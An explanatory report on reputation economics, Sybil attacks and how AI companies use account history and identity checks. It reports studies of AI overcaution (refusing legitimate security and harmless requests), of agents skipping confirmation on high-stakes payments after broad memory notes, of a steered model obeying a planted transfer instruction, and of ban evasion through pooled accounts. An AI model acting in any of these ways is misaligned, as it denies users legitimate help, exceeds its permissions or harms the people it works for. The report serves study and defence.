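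In Sobel's setting, a lie reveals that the adviser is an enemy. Real failures are often ambiguous, as when a borrower defaults and the lender cannot tell misfortune from fraud. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the theory to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as insiders who make announcements about an asset. The public cannot tell whether a false announcement was a lie or an honest mistake, so a dishonest insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out. Suppose that honest advisers are wrong 20% of the time and cheats are wrong 40% of the time. One wrong tip then raises the chance that an adviser is a cheat from 5% to only about 10%.

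This makes it possible to exploit a good reputation and then rebuild it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a strategy in which the sender reports honestly until trust reaches an upper threshold, passes off poor quality as good until trust falls below a lower one, and then returns to honesty. If the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.8, a trust score of 0.6 could belong to a sender who is telling the truth on the way up or one who is lying on the way down. Knowing whether the score is rising or falling helps to tell them apart.

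*Credibility Governance* (2026) proposes basing each participant's influence in a group on their credibility. It lists this kind of alternation among the threats it did not test, and suggests capping sudden gains in credibility, letting old credibility decay and auditing the participants with the most influence.

### Newcomers and discarded names

A person with a bad record can also abandon it and come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how this harms everyone else. In their model, a large population meets in random pairs, and each person chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a new name is free and indistinguishable from a genuine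 newcomer's. In each period, some people leave and others replace them, and people occasionally cheat by mistake.

If nobody could change names, everybody would cooperate, apart from mistakes, under a rule that people cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. When names are free, this rule fails because a cheat can gain the extra point and return as a newcomer whom others treat well. A harsher rule, under which everyone stops cooperating for good after the first offence, deters cheating in theory, but in a large population one mistake or one malicious person would end cooperation for everybody.

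Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established members sometimes take advantage of newcomers, who have to put up with it until they are established themselves. Someone who cheats and then starts again as a newcomer therefore loses as much as they gained by cheating. Friedman and Resnick give two examples from the early internet. Sellers on eBay waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to known buyers at once, and traders of Magic cards expected the person without a reputation to post their card first.

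The dues waste some of the benefit of cooperation. If a fraction α of the population leaves in each period, the average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α) instead of 1, so the loss is about 5% when 10% leave. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the population is large, mistakes happen and fewer than 30% leave in each period. Any stable arrangement has to leave newcomers, including honest ones, sufficiently worse off than established members, or cheats will keep coming back.

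An entry fee would make the dues explicit, but the same sum matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy members who care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating gains 1 point, so a fee must exceed 100 units to deter the wealthy. If 10% of members leave in each period, a poor member can expect to gain only about 10 points in a lifetime, so that fee would keep the poor out.

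Their preferred remedy is an intermediary that issues each person one permanent name for each setting, such as a group of support forums. A cryptographic method lets the intermediary certify the name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members could then trust newcomers who hold such a name, because a holder who cheated could not get another for that setting.

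In this model, cheating always gains one point, however long a member has been established, so modest dues are enough to deter it. In synthetic-identity fraud, the potential gain grows with the record because the credit limit does. Sam's maker accepts the refusals, the deposit and the low first limit because the eventual gain is many times larger. Dues discourage people from cheating in small ways and changing names, but they do much less to deter someone who accepts them to reach a large limit.

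### One operator, many accounts

The one-name remedy needs someone who can tell whether two applicants are different people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether computers on a network could do this for themselves if they knew one another only through messages and no central authority vouched for anyone. In a Sybil attack, one participant presents many identities. Under these conditions, the only direct way to show that two identities are distinct is to have them do something together that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute.

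Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest to pass.
- **Tests at different times.** An attacker can use the same resources for one identity after another, so the number of false identities has no limit.
- **Vouching.** If ten accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, then ten attackers, or fewer with enough resources, can vouch for as many false ones as they like.
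- **Uncoordinated vouching.** If 1,000 honest participants test newcomers at different times and ten of them are enough to vouch for someone, even the weakest attacker can obtain 100 identities.

Douceur concluded that a large system cannot realistically meet the conditions for keeping Sybil attacks out without a trusted authority. The cases in earlier sections fit these results closely. Merchants who verified several Google accounts with one phone number were reusing a resource between tests. A fraudster who adds new synthetic identities to an old one's credit card has set up a chain of vouching. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that a trusted authority gives each person only one identity. In practice, this takes manual or in-person checks, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

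Account age is an even weaker test than those Douceur considered, because all accounts age at the same time. Someone who registers 1,000 accounts today will, in a year, have 1,000 accounts that are each a year old, and will have waited no longer than someone who registered one. Only the upkeep grows with the number of accounts, and it may be close to nothing for idle ones. Douceur did identify a kind of test that continues to tie up resources, in which a computer has others store large amounts of data and repeatedly requests pieces of it. This would eventually expose an attacker who had promised the same storage space several times, but honest participants would have to give up most of their storage to pass.

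### What a long record does filter out

Lenders have relied on records for more than a century, even though these results can make records look worthless. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) gives the best theoretical case for them. In its model, lenders cannot see what borrowers do with their loans, only whether they have ever defaulted. Some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and others can choose between the two. Anyone who defaults gets no more credit.

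Under these rules, the share of risky borrowers among those with clean records falls over time as more of them default. Suppose that 30% of borrowers have risky projects, each with a 90% chance of success in any period, and that the rest are safe. After 12 periods, risky borrowers make up about 11% of those who have never defaulted, and after 24 periods about 3%. As this share falls, lenders can charge borrowers with clean records less interest. A short clean record is weak evidence that a borrower is safe, because most risky projects succeed in any one period.

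Cheaper credit also changes behaviour. It makes a good record an asset that a default would destroy, so borrowers who can choose their projects eventually switch to safe ones. But if many newcomers are risky, lenders have to charge them all high rates, which makes a good record worth less and a gamble more tempting. Diamond found that reputation may then restrain borrowers only after they have gone some time without defaulting, though it can work immediately if few are risky.

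Honest newcomers therefore pay more because lenders cannot yet tell them from dishonest ones. *Monitoring and Reputation* describes one way past this stage, in which new borrowers usually build a record by repaying a bank that monitors them, and then use the record to borrow without monitoring. Asano (2016), in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets*, added further market imperfections to Diamond's model and found that the restraint reputation places on borrowers can collapse as interest rates fall and borrowers become able to pledge more to their lenders.

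Diamond's assumptions exclude the bust-out. In his model, every loan is the same size, so a good record lowers the price of credit but never increases the amount at risk. Lenders can also destroy a defaulter's gains, an assumption Diamond includes to prevent borrowers from running off with the money. And his risky borrowers default by chance, so they cannot choose to look safe for two years. His result applies to reckless borrowers and to cheats who lack patience or skill. Such borrowers are probably numerous, since the alleged Pittsford scheme involved hardly any seasoning.

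Making a cheat wait also helps when the cheat is patient. In the starting case of the cashing-in model, a lender that offered the full $20,000 on the first day would lose all of it at once. Tying the limit to the record reduces the fraudster's average payoff to $8,500, even though the fraudster copies the record perfectly.

Screening for a clean record lowers the share of hostile accounts, but selection raises it again among those who apply for a privilege. In the earlier example of an AI company with 1,000 hostile accounts among 100,000, suppose that requiring a year's clean record removes 800 of them, because their owners misbehave early or give up. Only about 0.2% of the remaining accounts are hostile. But if the other 200 all apply for the privilege, along with the same 1,980 honest users, about 9% of applicants are hostile. That is much lower than the 34% without screening, and it might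 be good enough for a small increase in a credit limit. For a privilege that could allow serious harm in a single use, the company would need evidence that those 200 patient users could not produce just by waiting.

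## How AI assistants use account history and verified identity

OpenAI and Anthropic look mostly outside the account for evidence that a user can be trusted. Under their published rules as of late 2026, a risky account history brings extra checks, but a clean one does not by itself lead to fewer refusals. Users who want more help with sensitive work have to show who they are and what they do. The main exception is ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age, which can add or remove protections. The AI model also receives notes about the user, and experiments have found that these can change its answers without anyone at the company deciding that they should.

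| Mechanism | What it draws on | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account-level checks | Recent requests in biology and cybersecurity | Tightens |
| OpenAI's limits on API users | Repeated risky requests from a user or organisation | Tightens |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Account age, hours and patterns of use, topics, stated age | Tightens or relaxes |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Identity, intended work, account security | Relaxes |
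| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Identity, professional evidence, security controls | Relaxes |
| Memory in the model's prompt | Notes from earlier chats | Either, with no published rule |

### How a risky record tightens safeguards

OpenAI introduced its account-level checks for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of its mid-2026 models. The checks consider an account's recent biology and cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI planned for them to follow the account between ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. A day of security work in Codex could therefore slow down an unrelated chat about cooking. The checks stop once recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has ended. OpenAI gives no fixed length for that period, and new risky requests can extend it.

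A user who doesn't want to wait can sometimes retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use these checks. OpenAI presumably accepts this because a less capable model can do less harm with the same request.

Under this system, good behaviour returns a flagged account to the ordinary level of checking but never reduces checking below that level. A user with a clean three-year record gets the same treatment as one who joined last week, so seasoning an account brings no reward. A flagged user, however, has a reason to start again under a new name, the problem Friedman and Resnick described.

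OpenAI has separate rules for firms that use its API, which lets their software send requests to a model. If a firm's requests repeatedly reach high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue past a stated time, usually seven days, it ends the firm's access to the model. A firm can avoid losing access because of one customer by attaching a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for the person making the request, which the firm can derive from an email address without revealing the address. OpenAI can then delay that person's answers while it runs more checks, or block the identifier, which it says it cannot currently reverse.

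The rules for cybersecurity are more forgiving. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary loss of access, with a seven-day period and a way to appeal. If an organisation supplies identifiers for its users, OpenAI can suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. For organisations with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests, it also blocks individual requests that look suspicious, presumably because it has less history to examine afterwards.

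A safety identifier is only as reliable as the firm's control over its accounts, because OpenAI sees a code and relies on the firm to give the same person the same code each time.

These checks may be fairly new, or they may cover only a few subjects. For *The Violation State* (January 2026), researchers triggered ChatGPT's copyright safeguards in 30 separate sessions. ChatGPT behaved the same way at the start of each session, and the account received no warnings or added scrutiny. The researchers concluded that the safeguards worked within a session, but said that account-level systems might operate over a longer period. OpenAI may never have counted copyright violations towards an account's risk, since its later guidance concerns biology and cybersecurity.

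### ChatGPT's age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, when its user is typically active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. If OpenAI isn't confident about the user's age, it applies its protections for teenagers, which reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and dangerous viral challenges.

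The age estimate can change. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that an account may move from the adult version to the teenage one, even if the user gave a date of birth at sign-up. An account can also move out of the teenage version if the system determines that its user is an adult, in which case account history relaxes a safeguard without anyone checking a document.

Account age is better evidence of a user's age than of their honesty. If people must be at least 13 to open an account, anyone who has used the same account for five years is at least 18, but a fraudster who has waited five years may still be dishonest. The inference about age fails if the account has changed hands, and OpenAI does not disclose how much weight it gives to account age or how often its age estimates are wrong.

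An adult whose age OpenAI's prediction system has misjudged can verify it through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account and relies on the verification instead of the behavioural record.

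A correct age label doesn't guarantee suitable answers. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), researchers told a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, that its user was a teenager and asked it for recommendations. Its answers were unsuitable more often when the request contained no word hinting at explicit material. The gap persisted when they described the user in six other ways, including by exact age. The model evidently relied heavily on such warning words, even when given the user's age. ChatGPT has other safeguards around its models, so the experiment doesn't measure how well its version for teenagers works.

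### Daybreak and its tiers

OpenAI started its trusted-access programme for security work in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or an attacker. OpenAI therefore offered an "identity and trust-based framework" instead of relying only on the request.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Anthropic runs a similar one, the Cyber Verification Program, with three.

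| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Advanced, authorised security testing | Separate approval, and another for the strongest cyber model |
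| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business verification |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Professional evidence and at most 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Review with the US government and at most 25 users |

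OpenAI requires more approval for its more capable models. According to OpenAI, a user in Daybreak's Blue tier gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but ordinary safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where fewer refusals require the Red tier. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI places in its highest category of cybersecurity risk, needs an additional approval. Lenders also raise customers' limits in steps, usually because the customer has kept paying, but a Daybreak user can't reach the next tier just by behaving well in the current one.

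The ordinary safeguards also stay on by default after approval. An administrator must enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in the Codex app the user must then switch it on before making a request. Users in both tiers still get some refusals.

OpenAI assesses applicants on "identity and trust verification", risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It does not define trust verification, so an applicant's past use of ChatGPT could count in their favour. A paid contract does not guarantee approval.

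#### Protecting an approved account

A trusted account is worth stealing because whoever controls it can use its privileges. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes the company's response, a stricter sign-in method that disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts the user to new logins. From June 2026, OpenAI required this sign-in method for individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models.

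OpenAI now requires every individual member to have at least one physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Members who turn off the protection or no longer have a qualifying key can lose approval, and must repeat the identity check to reapply. A key makes account takeover much harder, but it can't stop an approved user from lending both the account and the key.

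OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again. It hasn't disclosed how many accounts were affected or whether anyone who should have failed verification had gained access. Banks face a similar problem with sleeper accounts that passed a weak check.

### Anthropic's evidence requirements

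Anthropic had a single level of access until October 2026, when it introduced three tiers. Its Cyber Verification Program asks individual applicants for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. The company aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which leaves little time for a deep investigation.

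Anthropic uses the same document check elsewhere in its products. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, users may face the check when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Anthropic also uses Persona, and it rejects photocopies and digital documents, including the mobile driving licences that US banks may now accept. Passing the check doesn't cancel a bad account history. Anthropic warns that it may still ban a verified account, for instance for repeated violations or because the user is under 18.

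Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work as well as identity. A security firm can qualify with an established testing accreditation, full membership of a recognised industry body or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually treats a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile as insufficient. This resembles a lender checking a Social Security number with the Social Security Administration instead of trusting the applicant's papers. The evidence must also show that someone outside the applicant's control has recognised the work, which goes beyond confirming that the applicant exists.

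The programme limits what an approved organisation can do with its status. An administrator can add staff without a new application, so Anthropic partly relies on the organisation to vouch for them. In the two higher tiers, however, new users must belong to the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 people. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies.

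Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid approved organisations from passing their access on to customers without separate permission. This rules out the equivalent of piggybacking, since a customer of an approved security firm can't benefit from the firm's record unless the AI company has also reviewed the service.

Members of Anthropic's programme meet fewer refusals, but they generally have to let the company retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

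### Where age itself counts

Anthropic accepts an applicant's history as evidence, but only history outside Claude. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with relevant certificates, and a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's internal testing team can support its application with a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, if the programme has run for at least 12 months.

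A bug bounty that has run for a year is better evidence that a company is legitimate than a year-old registration. A registered company can sit idle for a year as easily as a ChatGPT account can, and the New Jersey fraud ring ran 80 sham companies. A registration date alone would therefore be weak evidence, and Anthropic doesn't accept it without other evidence. A bug bounty takes money to run and involves outsiders who may complain if the company doesn't pay them, so an impostor would find a year of it much harder to fake.

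### Biology and other providers

Access for biologists is less developed. OpenAI says eligible researchers at approved organisations may be able to apply for trusted access, and it has a special programme for life-science work that needs a less restricted service. But *BioTIER* (July 2026), which introduces a test of how models handle biological risks, found that nobody had systematically deployed checks of institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity.

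The paper recommends dividing sensitive biology into two groups. Developers would remove the more dangerous material from training data and refuse requests for it from almost everyone. Verified scientists could access the rest under their institutions' oversight. The paper names several obstacles, including shared credentials, faked affiliations and uneven supervision across institutions. It also points out that a company needs to verify intent, which proof of employment at a laboratory does not establish.

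Google DeepMind outlined a permission check in 2025, but it was a research proposal and doesn't establish what Google's products do. The evidence that companies use account history to tighten restrictions and verification to relax them therefore comes from two companies, and only from what they publish. Both have reason to keep their detection methods secret, and an automated system might be less likely to flag a request from an account with a long, clean history even if neither company says so.

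### What reaches the model

A language model does not remember earlier chats by itself. The product around it stores information and adds some of it to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The software developer Simon Willison described an investigation by Johann Rehberger which indicated that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's past chats and inserted it into each new conversation.

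The inserted text could include account history. In an example from Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025), it listed the account's age (237 weeks), the number of days of recent activity, and the share of the last 121 messages classed as "bad interaction quality" (7%). These details resemble a lender's credit file. The example doesn't show that OpenAI meant the model to refuse fewer requests from older accounts, or that the model did so.

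According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now writes a prose profile of the user, divided into subjects such as work and travel, and updates it in the background. Some of the profile is inferred, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that users may not be able to see all of it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied ChatGPT data donated by 80 people and found that the system had created 96% of the stored memories without the user asking.

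Users therefore don't write most of their own records, but they do supply the conversations behind them, much as Sam's maker supplied the payments.

### Stored memories and refusals

Harmless memories can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) compared five models with and without memories of a user's everyday life, such as hobbies, work and future plans. The tests used five memory systems and ten invented users. The harmful requests came from existing safety tests, and each model with memory received three stored memories alongside a request. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful.

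| Model | Harmful answers without memory | Harmful answers with memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations, by 15.8% to 243.7% of its starting value. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-4o extra conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request. For requests on other subjects, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

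This suggests that a long history with the user did not in itself make the model more permissive. Instead, the memories seem to have provided an innocent explanation for a request that would otherwise have looked dangerous, an effect the researchers call intent legitimation. Adding a step to check for this effect before answering reduced it. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the memory systems were not the ones OpenAI or Anthropic use, so the figures don't describe today's ChatGPT or Claude.

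Background that offers no explanation can have the opposite effect. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) added a short biography of an ordinary office worker with common hobbies to 176 tasks for AI agents, which can use tools and carry out several steps. Another version of the biography also disclosed an unspecified mental health condition. Each task had a harmful and a harmless version.

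On harmful tasks, GPT 5.2 refused 48.9% of the time with no biography, 52.8% with one, and 59.1% when the biography also disclosed a condition. DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate rose from 47.7% to 56.8% and then 61.9%. Refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from 27.8% to 38.1% and then 46.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the person who disclosed a condition lost a good deal of legitimate help. The added effect of the disclosure was usually modest, and not all the differences were statistically reliable. The disclosure also gave little protection against deliberate attack. When Yildirim added text designed to suppress refusals, DeepSeek refused nothing, regardless of the biography.

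Harmless conduct within a conversation doesn't reliably earn trust either. As part of a larger study of persuasion, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Jordan asked each model for a critical opinion about a type of real institution, either immediately or after the model had answered a neutral factual question about the same type. Jordan made each of the 60 requests ten times under each condition.

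Asking the neutral question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant on seven. Opus 5 gave the opinion 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 10.8% after the neutral question. GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 58.8% and 41.0% of the time, respectively. One factual question is a very short record, and an opinion about an institution is much less dangerous than help with a weapon. Still, a harmless first request did not make these newer models more likely to grant the next one.

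### Permission that outlives its purpose

Memory can also make an agent less cautious when the user is honest. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

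The researchers then gave the agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing the destination of a large payment. An automatic judge rated the seriousness of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and that of the later tasks at 9. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

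Liang and colleagues describe the fault in terms of scope, meaning the situations a permission or note covers. If a user waives confirmation for deleting old files and the note reads "do not ask for confirmation", the note's scope is much broader than that of the original permission. The judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. An agent can also apply a correctly worded note too widely. When the researchers supplied the original conversation instead of a note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

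These tasks measured whether agents checked before acting, so the results are not direct evidence about refusals. The pattern does resemble that of a marketplace seller who earns good ratings on phone cases and then lists laptops. In both cases, a record of low-stakes dealings affects high-stakes ones because the record no longer shows what it covered. The trusting user can also bear the loss, since someone who waived confirmation for a file may later lose money on a payment the agent made without checking.

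### When users describe themselves

Users can also try to gain trust by stating who they are in a message. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but models refused 21.8% of those that mentioned the user's authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others.

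Students may have mentioned their role more often when a request was sensitive, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore reworded the requests to remove the claim, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% on the same tasks, so the claim itself seems to have increased refusals. The researchers suggest that models may associate it with attackers who pretend to be security researchers. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

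*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small open models by putting a claim of legal authority before each request. Refusals rose significantly for Llama, Gemma and Apertus, and claiming to act for a supreme court generally raised them more than claiming to be a lawyer. Qwen 3 hardly ever refused, with or without the claim. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), describes the requests as harmless and reports a much weaker effect in German than in French.

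A cautious model has some reason to discount claims it cannot check, but these models treated such claims as suspicious, which penalised people who were telling the truth. Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program avoid this problem by checking users and then recording their status outside the conversation.

Researchers can also change how far a model relies on its user by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 examples in which an assistant could complete a request with or without relying on an unverified claim. They used these to learn a direction v in the model's activations, then changed the activations h to h + αv. Across six open models, answers became more trusting when α was positive and less trusting when it was negative.

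Lasnier and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B summarise bank transactions that contained a planted instruction to send money. The model ignored the instruction and finished the summary when they turned its trust down, but made the transfer when they turned its trust up. They applied the change to information from tools as well as to the user's messages, so the demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of trust in the user. They also altered the model directly, so it's unclear whether a user's record would change its trust in the same way. If it did, an assistant that had come to trust its user might also become easier for a third party to deceive.

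### A proposal for a hidden trust score

*Trust and Context*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, proposes that an assistant use account history to help decide when to refuse a request. The assistant would keep a secret trust score for each user on each sensitive topic, such as self-harm, weapons or fraud. Everyone would start at zero, and admitting to deception or to misusing an earlier answer would lower the score. A user would need a high enough score to get an answer to a risky question. The assistant would also consider how recently the user had seemed distressed, and users could appeal to human reviewers.

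A shorter version, *A research seed seeking feedback on implementation and risks*, writes the score as T(u,k), the trust in user u on topic k. The assistant would combine this score with the timing of the request, any departure from the user's normal behaviour and the severity of the possible harm. The result would determine the response, which could be a full answer, a question about the user's purpose or a gentle refusal. The post suggests slow recovery of trust, random checks and secret rules to make the score harder to manipulate, but still lists manipulation as an open question.

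Users could recover lost trust through a period of harmless use, by accepting advice on coping or by seeking professional help. *Trust and Context* notes that sincere-sounding reflection would be very easy to fake, and leaves open whether good conduct should be able to raise the score above zero.

Whether a trust score can rise above that of a new account would largely determine how the system could be abused. Suppose new accounts start at zero, a deceptive request lowers the score by five points, and each month of harmless use raises it by one. If the score is capped at zero, nobody gains by building up an account's history, because a year of good behaviour leaves it no better than a new one. But a user at minus five can open another account and return to zero at once instead of waiting five months. If the score can keep rising, a user with 12 good months has 12 points to lose, which discourages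 small offences and makes opening a new account less attractive. But a patient impostor can also build up a high score, and accounts with high scores become worth stealing or selling.

Parts of the proposal seem to assume that scores can rise above zero. It refers to users with high trust, and the shorter version has the assistant question newcomers who ask something sensitive early on, so a score of zero cannot mean full trust. The original post also averages the topic scores into an overall score that could help a user obtain sensitive information. Someone could then earn trust on topics where good conduct is easy and use it on the topic they care about. Keeping the scores separate would prevent that, but harmless questions about a topic would still count toward its score, and a patient impostor can ask those as easily as anyone else.

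## Fraudulent, resold and stolen AI accounts

AI companies have found tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Most of the people behind them wanted large numbers of ordinary answers, which they could get from a new account as well as an old one. Some registered accounts in bulk, while others bought, shared or stole them. There is much less public evidence of people spending months building trust in one account to obtain a harmful answer.

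### Accounts registered in bulk

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but these campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

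Most of the requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In a typical example, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A single request could look harmless, and a reviewer who read one account's history would have seen a customer doing useful work. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of the same request arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

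Anthropic linked the accounts by their shared features, much as a bank links customers in a graph. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, common payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata (technical information accompanying each request), and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types.

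The three companies reached Claude through proxy services, which forward customers' requests to an AI company through the services' own accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic regards the mixing as a way to avoid detection. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) argues that this misreads a much larger market, in which proxies mainly serve ordinary developers. On that view, the unrelated requests may have been the network's normal business. In either case, the history of such an account combines many people's requests, so it is poor evidence about any one of them.

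The campaigns grew after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The second pool seems to have been a backup, since Anthropic doesn't report that its accounts had been aged or faced weaker safeguards.

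| Campaign | Period | Requests | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 10 days | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
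| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |

In the relaying case, Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, which an ordinary user could easily exceed, so limiting each account's usage would probably not have stopped the relaying. The requests came from Moonshot's customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model while Moonshot secretly forwarded their questions to Claude. Much of the accounts' history therefore came from people who didn't know the accounts existed.

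Anthropic made the attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some critics saw the February accusations as an attempt to keep a competitive advantage through tighter regulation. Others called the accusations hypocritical, since AI companies train their own models on copyrighted work. These objections concern Anthropic's motives and consistency, and don't cast much doubt on whether the accounts existed.

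Some of the fraudsters faked a reason to be trusted. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had most often exploited those routes to set up accounts. A person who falsely claims to be a student or a founder can benefit at once, without waiting to build up an account history.

### The grey market in AI access

The buyers Qian describes include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists. Many are in China, where they can't buy Claude directly. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people there can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a foreign phone number and payment method, but that Anthropic bans suspected Chinese users more aggressively. Buyers there can get accounts on the shopping site Taobao or the messaging service Telegram, or pay a proxy service,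 known in China as a "transfer station".

Low prices also attract buyers. Okta, which sells identity-management software, found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. Buyers can also gain some anonymity, although the reseller can read everything they send. Many resellers accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details, and the AI company may see only the reseller's internet address.

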